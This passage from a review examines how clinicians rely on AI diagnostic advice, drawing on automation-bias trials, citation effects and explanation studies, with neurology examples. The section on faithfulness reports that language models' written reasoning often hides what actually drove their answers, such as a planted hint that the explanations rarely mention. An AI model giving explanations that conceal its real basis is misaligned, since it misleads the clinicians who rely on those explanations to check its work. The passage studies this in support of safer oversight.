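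*Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, sets out a marking scheme that gives points for the findings as well as the diagnosis, much like the one Goh and colleagues used. A clinician who cited an electromyogram that did not exist could therefore lose points even if the final diagnosis was right.

Physicians averaged 73.3% with the flawed advice and 84.9% with the sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 18.9). The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives a slightly wider interval of 8.3 to 19.7. It also reports that the physicians' top-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time with flawed advice and 90.5% with sound advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

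These averages understate the effect, because even the group with flawed advice had sound advice on half of its cases. If both groups did equally well on those cases, and all six cases were about equally hard, physicians given a planted error chose the right diagnosis only about 62% of the time. Some of them never looked at the advice, so the figure for those who read it may be lower.

The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group working without a model, so it can't show that the physicians would have done better with no AI. The same team's separate trial of 60 AI-trained physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did test access to a model. Physicians scored 71.4% with it and 42.6% without it, according to Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted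 Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Physicians whose advice was wrong half the time may therefore still have done better than they would have alone. But the two trials recruited separately and may have used cases of different difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Everyone in the Lahore trial took the 20-hour course, so the trial also cannot show whether the course helped, only that it was not enough. Researchers have since tried adding warning signals to the advice, as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

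### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who proposed the four zones for dividing tasks, object that wrong information from a colleague misleads doctors too. If so, Qazi and colleagues measured the harm of bad advice in general, not of AI in particular. Giving another group of physicians the same errors under a colleague's name would show whether the harm is specific to AI. Adding a group with no advice would show how many physicians make the same mistakes on their own.

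In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy sharply, and the stated source made no significant difference.

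A later study with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice. Physicians were more accurate when they thought an AI had given it. The AI label may therefore give advice some extra influence, but Zwaan and colleagues seem largely right that doctors follow bad advice from either source.

Gaube and colleagues used short, fixed suggestions, but a language model can write a page of fluent argument for a wrong answer. It can also invent evidence such as an electromyogram result, while a colleague who cites one has usually seen it. A hospital choosing between a model and a second colleague to advise its doctors needs to know which misleads them more. The comparison matters less if the hospital relies on clinicians to catch the model's errors, because a missed error harms the patient whether it came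 from a model or a colleague.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, 31 of whom had neurological or neuromuscular conditions. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only 140 of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of the 51 consultations (57%) where the doctor could see the suggestion and in 19 of the 47 (40%) where it was hidden.

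Doctors who were not shown the AI's mistake often made the same one. Counting all 57% as automation bias would therefore greatly exaggerate the AI's influence. The remaining 17-point gap could be due to chance. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

### An earlier test with an unaided baseline

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. The AI read images and was not a language model, and the study ended in January 2023, so it provides little evidence about today's systems. But each clinician assessed two cases without AI, which provided the baseline that the Lahore trial lacked.

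Clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73.0%. A standard model's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3. Among clinicians who also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction, biased predictions lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. The images should have revealed the bias, since the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80.

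Biased predictions lowered accuracy nearly four times as much as standard predictions raised it. Based on these figures, showing predictions without explanations would improve average accuracy only if fewer than about one in five predictions were biased (2.9 ÷ 14.2 ≈ 20%).

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Clinicians in practice can also learn from their patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether such evidence would correct misplaced trust. Their 223 participants, recruited through an online survey platform, said they were physicians. In an imagined scenario, they decided whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. After each decision, participants immediately learned whether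 that patient had recovered.

The classification was uninformative in both experiments. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
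| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug works equally for all: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Drug does nothing: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The participants' own choices helped to make the false labels look right. In the first experiment they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would get better. The average participant also left only three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what would have happened without the drug.

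A neurologist could have the same problem with a model that predicts who will respond to a drug for preventing migraine. People tend to seek help during a bad spell, and many would then improve without the drug. If the neurologist treats nearly everyone the model recommends, most of those patients will seem to confirm its prediction.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the AI may have been sensible at first. The participants knew nothing else about the disease and were not told whether anyone had validated the classification. These reasons justify the early treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which participants gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments included no labels from a human expert, so the objection about colleagues applies here too.

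### Why the rates differ so much

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found that participants abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI output in only 7% of AI-supported assessments. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task after a two-week break, this time seeing estimates from an image-reading AI. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test.

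Of the 560 assessments with AI, 38 moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, in line with the AI's output, and 29 moved from wrong to right. On average, though, the AI brought the estimates closer to the true percentages. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because a pathologist who estimates 23% one day might well estimate 27% two weeks later.

The 7% is low partly because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist's initial answer was wrong. In those assessments, wrong AI advice could not have overturned a correct answer.

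*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports on 46 dermatology physicians who made 736 decisions before and after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them, which is 35% of those cases (a retention rate of 65%) but only 2.3% of all decisions.

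| Experiment | Source of the wrong advice | Cases counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qazi and colleagues | Errors planted in three of six cases | All six cases | Top diagnosis right in 76.1%, against 90.5% with sound advice |
| Jabbour and colleagues | A deliberately biased image model | Cases with biased predictions | Accuracy 11.3 points below the unaided baseline |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | An assistant's own mistakes | Consultations with a wrong suggestion | Doctor's diagnosis matched it in 57%, or 40% when hidden |
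| Rosbach and colleagues | An image model's own mistakes | All AI-supported assessments | Right judgement overturned in 7% |
| Chanda and colleagues | A language model's own mistakes | Cases where only the physician was right | Right answer given up in 35% |

Some studies use measures that do not separate good advice from bad. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to the AI's, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards the AI's answer. If a neurologist estimates a patient's stroke risk at 10%, sees the model's estimate of 30% and settles on 20%, the weight is (20 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues found an average of about 0.5 on a similar scale. Moving halfway is harmless or helpful if the advice is good, so the weight measures influence rather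 than error.

The kind of error also matters. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice did the most harm on X-rays where the abnormality was in an often overlooked place, such as behind the heart. An electromyogram invented by a model is easier to catch, because the clinician only has to search the case for it. A model's claim that a reflex is brisk would be harder to check if the clinician had not tested the reflex.

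Time pressure did not make the pathologists' errors more frequent. They overturned 19 correct judgements in 280 assessments with a ten-second countdown and 19 in 280 without it. But under pressure their errors were larger, averaging 28 percentage points from the true value instead of 19, and they gave the AI's estimate more weight. A countdown is a crude imitation of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of patients waiting.

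Physicians may also defer more to a language model when they see its explanation before forming their own view, as they did in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

All these experiments contained far more errors than a clinic would tolerate from a model in daily use, which inflates the total harm. The high error rate could also make each error easier to catch, since a clinician who has found one mistake has reason to look for more.

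### Who is most susceptible

The clearest evidence that experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong advice comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

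Specialist knowledge also helped in the study by Gaube and colleagues, where each physician saw two cases with wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% got both cases wrong and 28% got both right, compared with 42% and 17% of the other physicians. Two cases are too few to reliably identify a gullible individual, and none of the personal traits the researchers measured predicted who would go wrong. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied somewhat less on the AI.

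This matters for clinicians who consult a model about questions outside their field. A family doctor who rarely sees myasthenia gravis is in roughly the same position as the inexperienced mammogram reader, with less knowledge for judging a confident suggestion of ALS. A neurologist would probably do better, but these experiments mostly tested other specialists and generalists, so we can only guess how much better.

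AI advice might make doctors less accurate on easy cases. Cusacovich and colleagues found that doctors using the assistant were 44 percentage points more accurate than doctors without it on the hardest quarter of cases, but 8 points less accurate on the easiest quarter. However, they ranked the cases by how well the doctors without AI had done on them. Some cases will have looked easy only because those few doctors happened to get them right, and the AI group would then seem to do worse on them by chance.

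### When clinicians reject right advice

Clinicians also lose accuracy when they ignore correct advice from a model. Bentegeac and colleagues gave difficult written cases to 97 clinicians, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI group listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 25.4% of cases before seeing GPT-5's suggestions and in 57.5% after, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. In 178 cases the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the clinician corrected the answer in only 85 of them (48%).

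The group without AI scored 37.2%, well above the AI group's score on its first answers. Clinicians who knew they would get AI help may have put less effort into their first attempt. If so, some of the 85 corrections were diagnoses they could have reached alone.

In this trial, clinicians changed only 1 of 69 right answers (1.5%) to a wrong one after a mistaken suggestion. But the 69 appear to be all of the right first answers, including those where GPT-5 agreed, so the 1.5% can't be compared with the 35% from the dermatology study.

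The dermatology physicians had an adoption rate of 64.3%. With the model's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The counts imply that the model alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians caught 31 of its errors but failed to adopt 61 of its right answers, and they abandoned six right answers that the model had also given. To beat the model with everything else unchanged, they would have needed an adoption rate above about 85%. The questions came from existing test sets that the model may have seen in training, so its lead could be smaller with new patients.

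Clinicians in the Kenyan clinics also often failed to act fully on red alerts that experts considered sound. Rejecting good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice. If a model correctly suggests myasthenia gravis and the doctor dismisses it, the patient may go months without treatment. Training that only makes clinicians more suspicious would raise the retention rate but lower the adoption rate, and with an accurate model the drop in adoption could easily be the larger effect.

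### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Doctors tend to describe themselves as careful users. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of German trainees in general practice, one trainee said, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Most of the others agreed that the decision stayed with the physician, though three recalled cases in which a model's output had nearly swayed them.

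Experiments give little reason to think such statements predict behaviour. The radiologists in the study by Gaube and colleagues rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, yet they followed it just as often. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither participants' ratings of the AI's reliability nor their opinions of AI in general predicted how much they let the labels guide treatment. The participants may not have known their own attitudes well, or the questions may have been too general to capture how they felt about this particular system.

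Confidence in a particular judgement was more closely related to reliance on the AI. Pathologists who felt surer of an estimate made with the AI tended to rely on it more, while those who felt surer of their unaided estimate relied on it slightly less. If a hospital asks doctors whether they feel confident using a model, those who report the most confidence could therefore be those who check its output least. The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues raises a similar concern, since most participants did not notice that the AI had become unreliable.

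Evidence from working clinics is more encouraging but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. If doctors had routinely copied the chatbot, the two sets would probably have differed noticeably. But the researchers planted no errors in the chatbot's advice, and the notes of a doctor who accepted one wrong suggestion in fifty would look much like everyone else's.

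## Whether clinicians can understand a model's reasoning

Clinicians can catch an invented finding, such as the electromyogram in the Lahore trial, by comparing a model's explanation with the patient's record. This comparison won't reveal a problem if the facts in the explanation are all true but had little to do with the answer. The FDA's independent-review test assumes that clinicians can examine the basis of a recommendation, so it matters whether the explanation gives the real basis.

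### What a clinician may see

A model's answer can come with up to four kinds of support.

| What the clinician sees | What it can reveal | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written rationale: a short justification of the answer | Invented or misread findings, and gaps in the argument | Look up each finding in the record, then look for important findings that the rationale omits |
| Reasoning trace: the steps written on the way to the answer, sometimes including searches and calculations | Which diagnoses came up, and where the plan changed | Compare the inputs to each step with the record, such as the time of onset or the kidney function used to set a dose |
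| Cited sources | Whether published evidence backs a claim | Find the relevant sentence in the source, and compare the people it describes with this patient |
| Confidence figure | Which answers are more likely to be wrong, if the figure is well calibrated | See whether key results are missing from the record, and compare past figures with confirmed diagnoses in similar patients |

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians' scepticism often came from being unable to see how a model had gathered its evidence. A reasoning trace could help, but users do not always get one. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's older o3 model because newer models hid many of their intermediate steps.

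The confidence figure is the hardest of the four to check because it comes without a reason. A figure of 70% might reflect a missing MRI or two diseases that look alike, and these call for different next steps. Models have been poor at explaining why they are uncertain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2025), off-the-shelf models scored 0.45–0.56 for explaining a diagnosis but averaged 0.02 for explaining why it was uncertain. Further training raised the score for explaining uncertainty to 0.21–0.25.

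### Faithful or only plausible

A model's explanation can be plausible, giving reasons that could have produced the answer, without being faithful, which requires giving the reasons that actually did. Suppose a model diagnoses Parkinson's disease in a man with a tremor and cites the slowness and stiffness of his right arm. The deciding factor may have been levodopa, a Parkinson's drug, on his medication list. The explanation would be medically sound, but the neurologist would not know that the model had largely repeated an earlier doctor's opinion.

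*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that an explanation can be correct and complete even if the stated reasons did not cause the answer. Even careful reading therefore cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. Testing this requires changing the input and running the model again. In this example, a tester could delete levodopa from the medication list, then restore it and change the right arm findings to normal. If only the first change altered the diagnosis, the stated reasons did not determine it.

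Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a test of this kind on six models with 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed the concepts from the question one at a time:

Faithfulness score = concepts whose removal changed the answer ÷ concepts cited

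The average score was 23.3%. Symptoms had the lowest score of the main categories, at 19.2%, and anatomical findings the highest, at 31.8%.

One question described a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts, and removing three of them changed its answer, for a score of 60%. One of the three was the heart defect, but the other two, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, were the model's own conclusions and do not appear in the printed case description. There may have been little to remove for those two, in which case the answer could have changed by chance.

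A faithful explanation can still score low. A neurologist might diagnose myasthenia gravis from drooping eyelids, weakness that worsens through the day, and antibodies. If any one of these were missing, the neurologist would probably reach the same diagnosis, so the explanation would score zero even though all three findings had contributed. This could partly explain why right answers scored lower than wrong ones (21% against 40%), since several findings often point to the right answer in an easy case. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models also reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards, but their test cannot distinguish between these two causes.

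In the same study, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of their cited concepts. Some of this mismatch may come from wording, because even the same model repeated few of its own concepts when asked again. Still, a clinic that uses a second model as a check should not assume that models that agree on a diagnosis also agree on the reasons for it.

### What happens when the patient changes

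Reversing a finding is a stronger test than deleting it, because a reader would expect the explanation to reflect the new fact. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, reversed findings in medical exam questions. In one example, they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug.

The table shows how often 11 openly available models registered changes in age, sex, severity, or whether a finding was present. Subtracting the published percentages gave the figures for responses that mentioned the change but kept the same answer, and for those that gave a new answer without mentioning the change.

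| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in nearly all of them. An unchanged answer was therefore usually acceptable, and a sensible explanation need not repeat every detail. The 16.6% of cases in which the answer changed and the text did not indicate why are harder to excuse.

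The researchers also deleted or altered steps in the models' written reasoning and had the models continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of 14 models. Nine of the models did about as well, in the median case, without writing any reasoning. Xu, Gao and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not determine the answer. Decorative reasoning can still help a reader spot a mistake, and it may still accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

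Most of these models were small and are now old. Of the two trained specifically to reason, HuatuoGPT-o1 ignored the edit in both its text and its answer 80% of the time, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 51% of the time. The researchers did not store the reasoning of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, so the table does not cover them or current models.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro). On 100 exam questions, blacking out the words that supported one step of the reasoning changed the answer only about 10% of the time. As with myasthenia gravis, the remaining findings may often have been enough to reach the same answer.

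Their other test is easier to interpret. They added a hint that a particular wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option in 74–85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while those of ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Nothing in a patient's chart would be as blunt as this hint, but an old diagnosis in a referral letter could have a similar effect. A clinician who read only the model's medical argument would not know that its answer came from the letter.

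A subtler cue, putting the right answer in position B in every worked example in the prompt, had almost no effect on whether the models favoured B. Some irrelevant cues therefore influence models more than others, and a hospital would have to test the ones likely to appear in its own records.

Research outside medicine also gives mixed results. The review of clinical-reasoning rubrics cites a 2025 study by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that models sometimes justified answers after the fact even when nobody had planted a cue. How often this happened varied widely between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes other work in which the reasoning a model wrote before answering seemed more faithful than the explanation it gave to the user. Access to the full trace may therefore be useful, though nobody has shown this for neurologic patients. The medical tests above used multiple-choice questions,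 whereas a neurologist's patient may return several times with new findings.

### Searches and calculations in a reasoning trace

Some traces contain evidence that a clinician can check without knowing whether the written reasoning is faithful. In one of Yan and colleagues' cases, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine. With tools, it first proposed the same drug, then flagged the asthma, found a warning in a guideline and switched to verapamil. A physician could confirm the asthma in the chart and the warning in the guideline.

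Three physicians compared reasoning traces for 315 cases with images, 34 of them involving the nervous system. They preferred the version with tools in 84.1% of cases. Their main reason was most often that it cited a guideline or paper, and next most often that its reasoning pointed to a specific part of the image. In the 50 cases where they did not prefer it, they most often complained that the reasoning was circular, or that it had found relevant evidence but misapplied it.

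The version with tools was right in only 34.9% of cases. Physicians ranked 23.9% of its wrong answers as the ones they would most rely on. Of its 154 top-ranked answers, 49 (32%) were wrong. But the physicians had to rank three models' answers in every case, so one answer came first even if all three were bad. Yan and colleagues count the wrong top-ranked answers as over-reliance, which probably overstates how many the physicians would have used on a patient.

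The physicians were better at judging answers from the version with tools. They gave a lower rank to only 5 of its 110 correct answers, compared with 37 of 70 from the version without tools. Visible searches may help physicians recognise good advice, but the version with tools was also more accurate, so its answers may simply have been better.

### Whether the cited sources are any good

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts checked each stage of a typical retrieval system. They made 80,482 judgements about 200 questions and the answers that two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, gave with and without retrieval.

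Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained information that a good answer needed, and for 31% of questions none did. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages the models cited were relevant. The models also added references from outside the retrieved set. In a sample of these, the researchers could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's references and 77% of Llama's.

Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's responses that were factually sound from 68% to 62%. In a later test, better search queries and a filter for irrelevant passages improved on the standard retrieval system for all nine models, but the two strongest did no better than they had without retrieval. Even when retrieval adds little accuracy, it can still give the clinician something to check.

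An irrelevant citation was only a weak sign that a statement was wrong. GPT-4o's statements were factual 95.2% of the time when they cited an irrelevant passage and 97.1% of the time when they cited a relevant one. The gap was wider for Llama, at 85.3% and 94.0%. When a clinician finds that a cited source does not support a claim, the claim may well still be true.

Retrieved passages may also help a clinician directly. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), a radiologist did better on one set of questions when given the same passages as the model. On a second set, the gain could have been due to chance.

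### When a citation seems to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, the assistant in the dermatology study, to find out how citations affect physicians' judgement. CORA searched guidelines and a textbook, repeated the search if the results seemed insufficient, and passed the best passages to Llama-4 Scout, a freely downloadable model. The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

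With CORA's help, 37 physicians became more accurate, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The citations were a useful sign of whether CORA was right. It was correct on 92.9% of questions where most raters judged at least one cited passage supportive, and on 65.8% of the others.

Physicians relied on CORA very differently depending on how they had judged its citations.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
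| --- | --- | --- |
| Only CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Only physician right: physician kept the answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation because it makes the answer look verifiable.

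A calculation from the published counts shows that the physicians could have corrected 171 of their 215 initial wrong answers by using CORA's. CORA was wrong in 48 of the 521 instances where the physicians had started with the right answer.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians alone | | 521 of 736 (70.8%) |
| Physicians with CORA | 498 kept + 110 corrected | 608 of 736 (82.6%) |
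| CORA alone | (521 − 48) + 171 | 644 of 736 (87.5%) |
| Perfect selective reliance | 521 + 171 | 692 of 736 (94.0%) |

With perfect selective reliance, physicians would keep every right answer of their own and adopt every right answer that only CORA gave. No real group of physicians could be expected to do this, but it would produce 48 more correct decisions than CORA alone.

Clinicians lost far more right answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, although the fall in retention is the more alarming result. Even when CORA gave no supportive citation, it was right and the clinician wrong in 50 of the 75 cases where only one of them was right. Ignoring every answer without a convincing source would therefore have done harm in this study.

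The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had persuaded may have rated the passages more generously. The 34.8% figure comes from 23 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17–53%. No group saw the answers without citations, and some physicians may have corrected themselves simply because they had a second attempt. A better experiment would randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or merely share their topic.

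### Who benefits from an explanation

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned which explanations 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians saw. Their paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, is the preprint of the *Nature Medicine* study that Columbia University described. Everyone saw an image model's prediction. Some saw only its confidence alongside the prediction, and others also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation from GPT-4V, an older language model that can read images.

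GPT-4V had not made the prediction, so its text could not faithfully explain how the image model had reached it. When the image model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole in terms that fitted melanoma.

In one study, lay people tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles with the help of a model. With a written explanation, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the model's prediction was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With only the prediction and its confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the prediction was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. On these figures, adding the explanation improves lay people's average accuracy if the model is right more than about 58% of the time. The model in the study was right 83% of the time, but the explanation still made its errors more harmful.

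Wrong predictions made little difference to the physicians, who had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Xu, Hu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and medical students deferred more on the same task. But the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so there were few correct diagnoses for wrong advice to change. This is weak evidence that a neurologist would resist wrong advice about a disease they usually recognise.

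Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They gained 25.8 points with it and 17.7 with the written explanation, but that difference could be due to chance. The written explanation did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, which could help them decide when to seek a second opinion.

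*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomised experiment with 2,020 assessments by radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy by 12.2% over no model and by 7.2% over a diagnosis without an explanation. A list of competing diagnoses helped less. Explanations can therefore help specialists whether or not they reflect how the model reached its diagnosis, perhaps because they draw attention to a finding the radiologist can then look for in the image. But the average gain does not show whether the reasoning also made wrong answers more convincing.

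Explanations may not protect clinicians from a model's errors. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, image explanations did not remove the harm from biased predictions.

Physicians may want a different kind of explanation from the kind software produces. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), physicians read computer-generated arguments for a diagnosis of focal epilepsy, in which seizures start in one part of the brain. Most would not have used similar arguments with a colleague, though they rated the arguments' plausibility and completeness more favourably.

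### Checking one neurologic recommendation

In an invented case, a 67-year-old woman has had numb, clumsy hands for six months. The numbness wakes her at night, and she has started to stumble. Her notes record brisk knee reflexes and a big toe that moves upwards when the examiner strokes the sole. A model diagnoses carpal tunnel syndrome, in which a nerve is squeezed at the wrist, and recommends splints. It mentions the numb hands and the disturbed sleep, gives its confidence as 90%, and cites a guideline on splints.

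The clinician first checks the notes for the two findings the model used. Both are there, so the rationale contains no invented facts. But the notes do not say which fingers are numb. Carpal tunnel syndrome usually spares the little finger, so the clinician should ask the patient whether hers is numb and test the feeling in it.

The rationale leaves out the stumbling, the brisk reflexes and the upward-moving toe. These are the most worrying findings in the notes, and a reader who checked only the model's stated reasons would miss them.

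Brisk knee reflexes and a toe that moves upwards point to the brain or spinal cord, because a squeezed nerve at the wrist cannot cause them. Damage to the cord in the neck could explain the signs in both her hands and her legs. In someone her age, worn discs and bone often press on the cord there. She may also have carpal tunnel syndrome, but splints would not treat her neck, and a delay could leave her with permanent weakness.

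The guideline is real and recommends splints for mild carpal tunnel syndrome. It supports the treatment if the diagnosis is right, but it isn't evidence that she has the condition. The 90% confidence figure doesn't help either, unless the clinic knows how often the model has been right about similar patients at that level.

To see whether the leg findings affected the answer, the clinician can start a new conversation and enter the same notes with normal reflexes, a normal toe response and steady walking. Each version needs several runs, because answers can vary by chance. If the model recommends splints for the same reasons every time, the leg findings probably made no difference. If it suggests a neck MRI only after the clinician points out those findings, the new advice is better, but the clinician supplied the reasoning.

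The clinician should also decide which test results would change the plan. If an MRI showed no pressure on the spinal cord in the neck, she would look for a cause in the rest of the cord and the brain. A nerve test that showed slowing at the wrist would confirm carpal tunnel syndrome but would not explain the stumbling, so she would need the MRI either way.

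## Whether model accuracy holds across neurologic conditions

Suppose 90 of 100 patients with numb hands have carpal tunnel syndrome and 10 have pressure on the spinal cord in the neck. A model that correctly diagnoses 95% of the first group and 30% of the second will diagnose 88 or 89 of the 100 correctly. Its overall accuracy looks good, but it misses seven of the ten patients with spinal cord pressure, who could lose the ability to walk.

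Uneven results like this are likely in neurology because the conditions differ so much. Textbooks, journals and websites often discuss migraine, so a model learns from far more descriptions of it than of a rare inherited coordination disorder. Doctors diagnose migraine mainly from what the patient tells them, but they need to watch someone move to diagnose Parkinson's disease, and they usually need an MRI to diagnose multiple sclerosis. Some false alarms also do more harm than others. A wrongly flagged message takes a nurse a minute to read, but a false diagnosis of epilepsy can lead to years of unnecessary drugs and the loss of a driving licence.

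Cases of the same condition also vary in difficulty. In a 2023 test that Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis among its top three in 52% of 29 written neurology cases. The review gives its accuracy as 93% on the easy cases and 0% on the hard ones, so the overall figure doesn't represent its performance on either group.

### What the 36 studies cover

The 36 studies in that review are spread very unevenly across eight subspecialties. Nine concern epilepsy, nine general neurology and eight stroke. The other ten cover multiple sclerosis and related immune diseases, movement disorders, nerve and muscle disease, brain tumours and neurological intensive care.

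One of the six prospective studies in the review by Gorenshtein and colleagues scored chatbots' answers to 30 common questions about migraine. They counted none of the eight stroke studies as prospective, although their table labels one that way. That study concerned questions about rehabilitation, so none of the eight tested stroke treatment advice on patients as they arrived. Gorenshtein and colleagues rated all 36 studies in the review at high risk of bias, partly because 94% lacked external validation.

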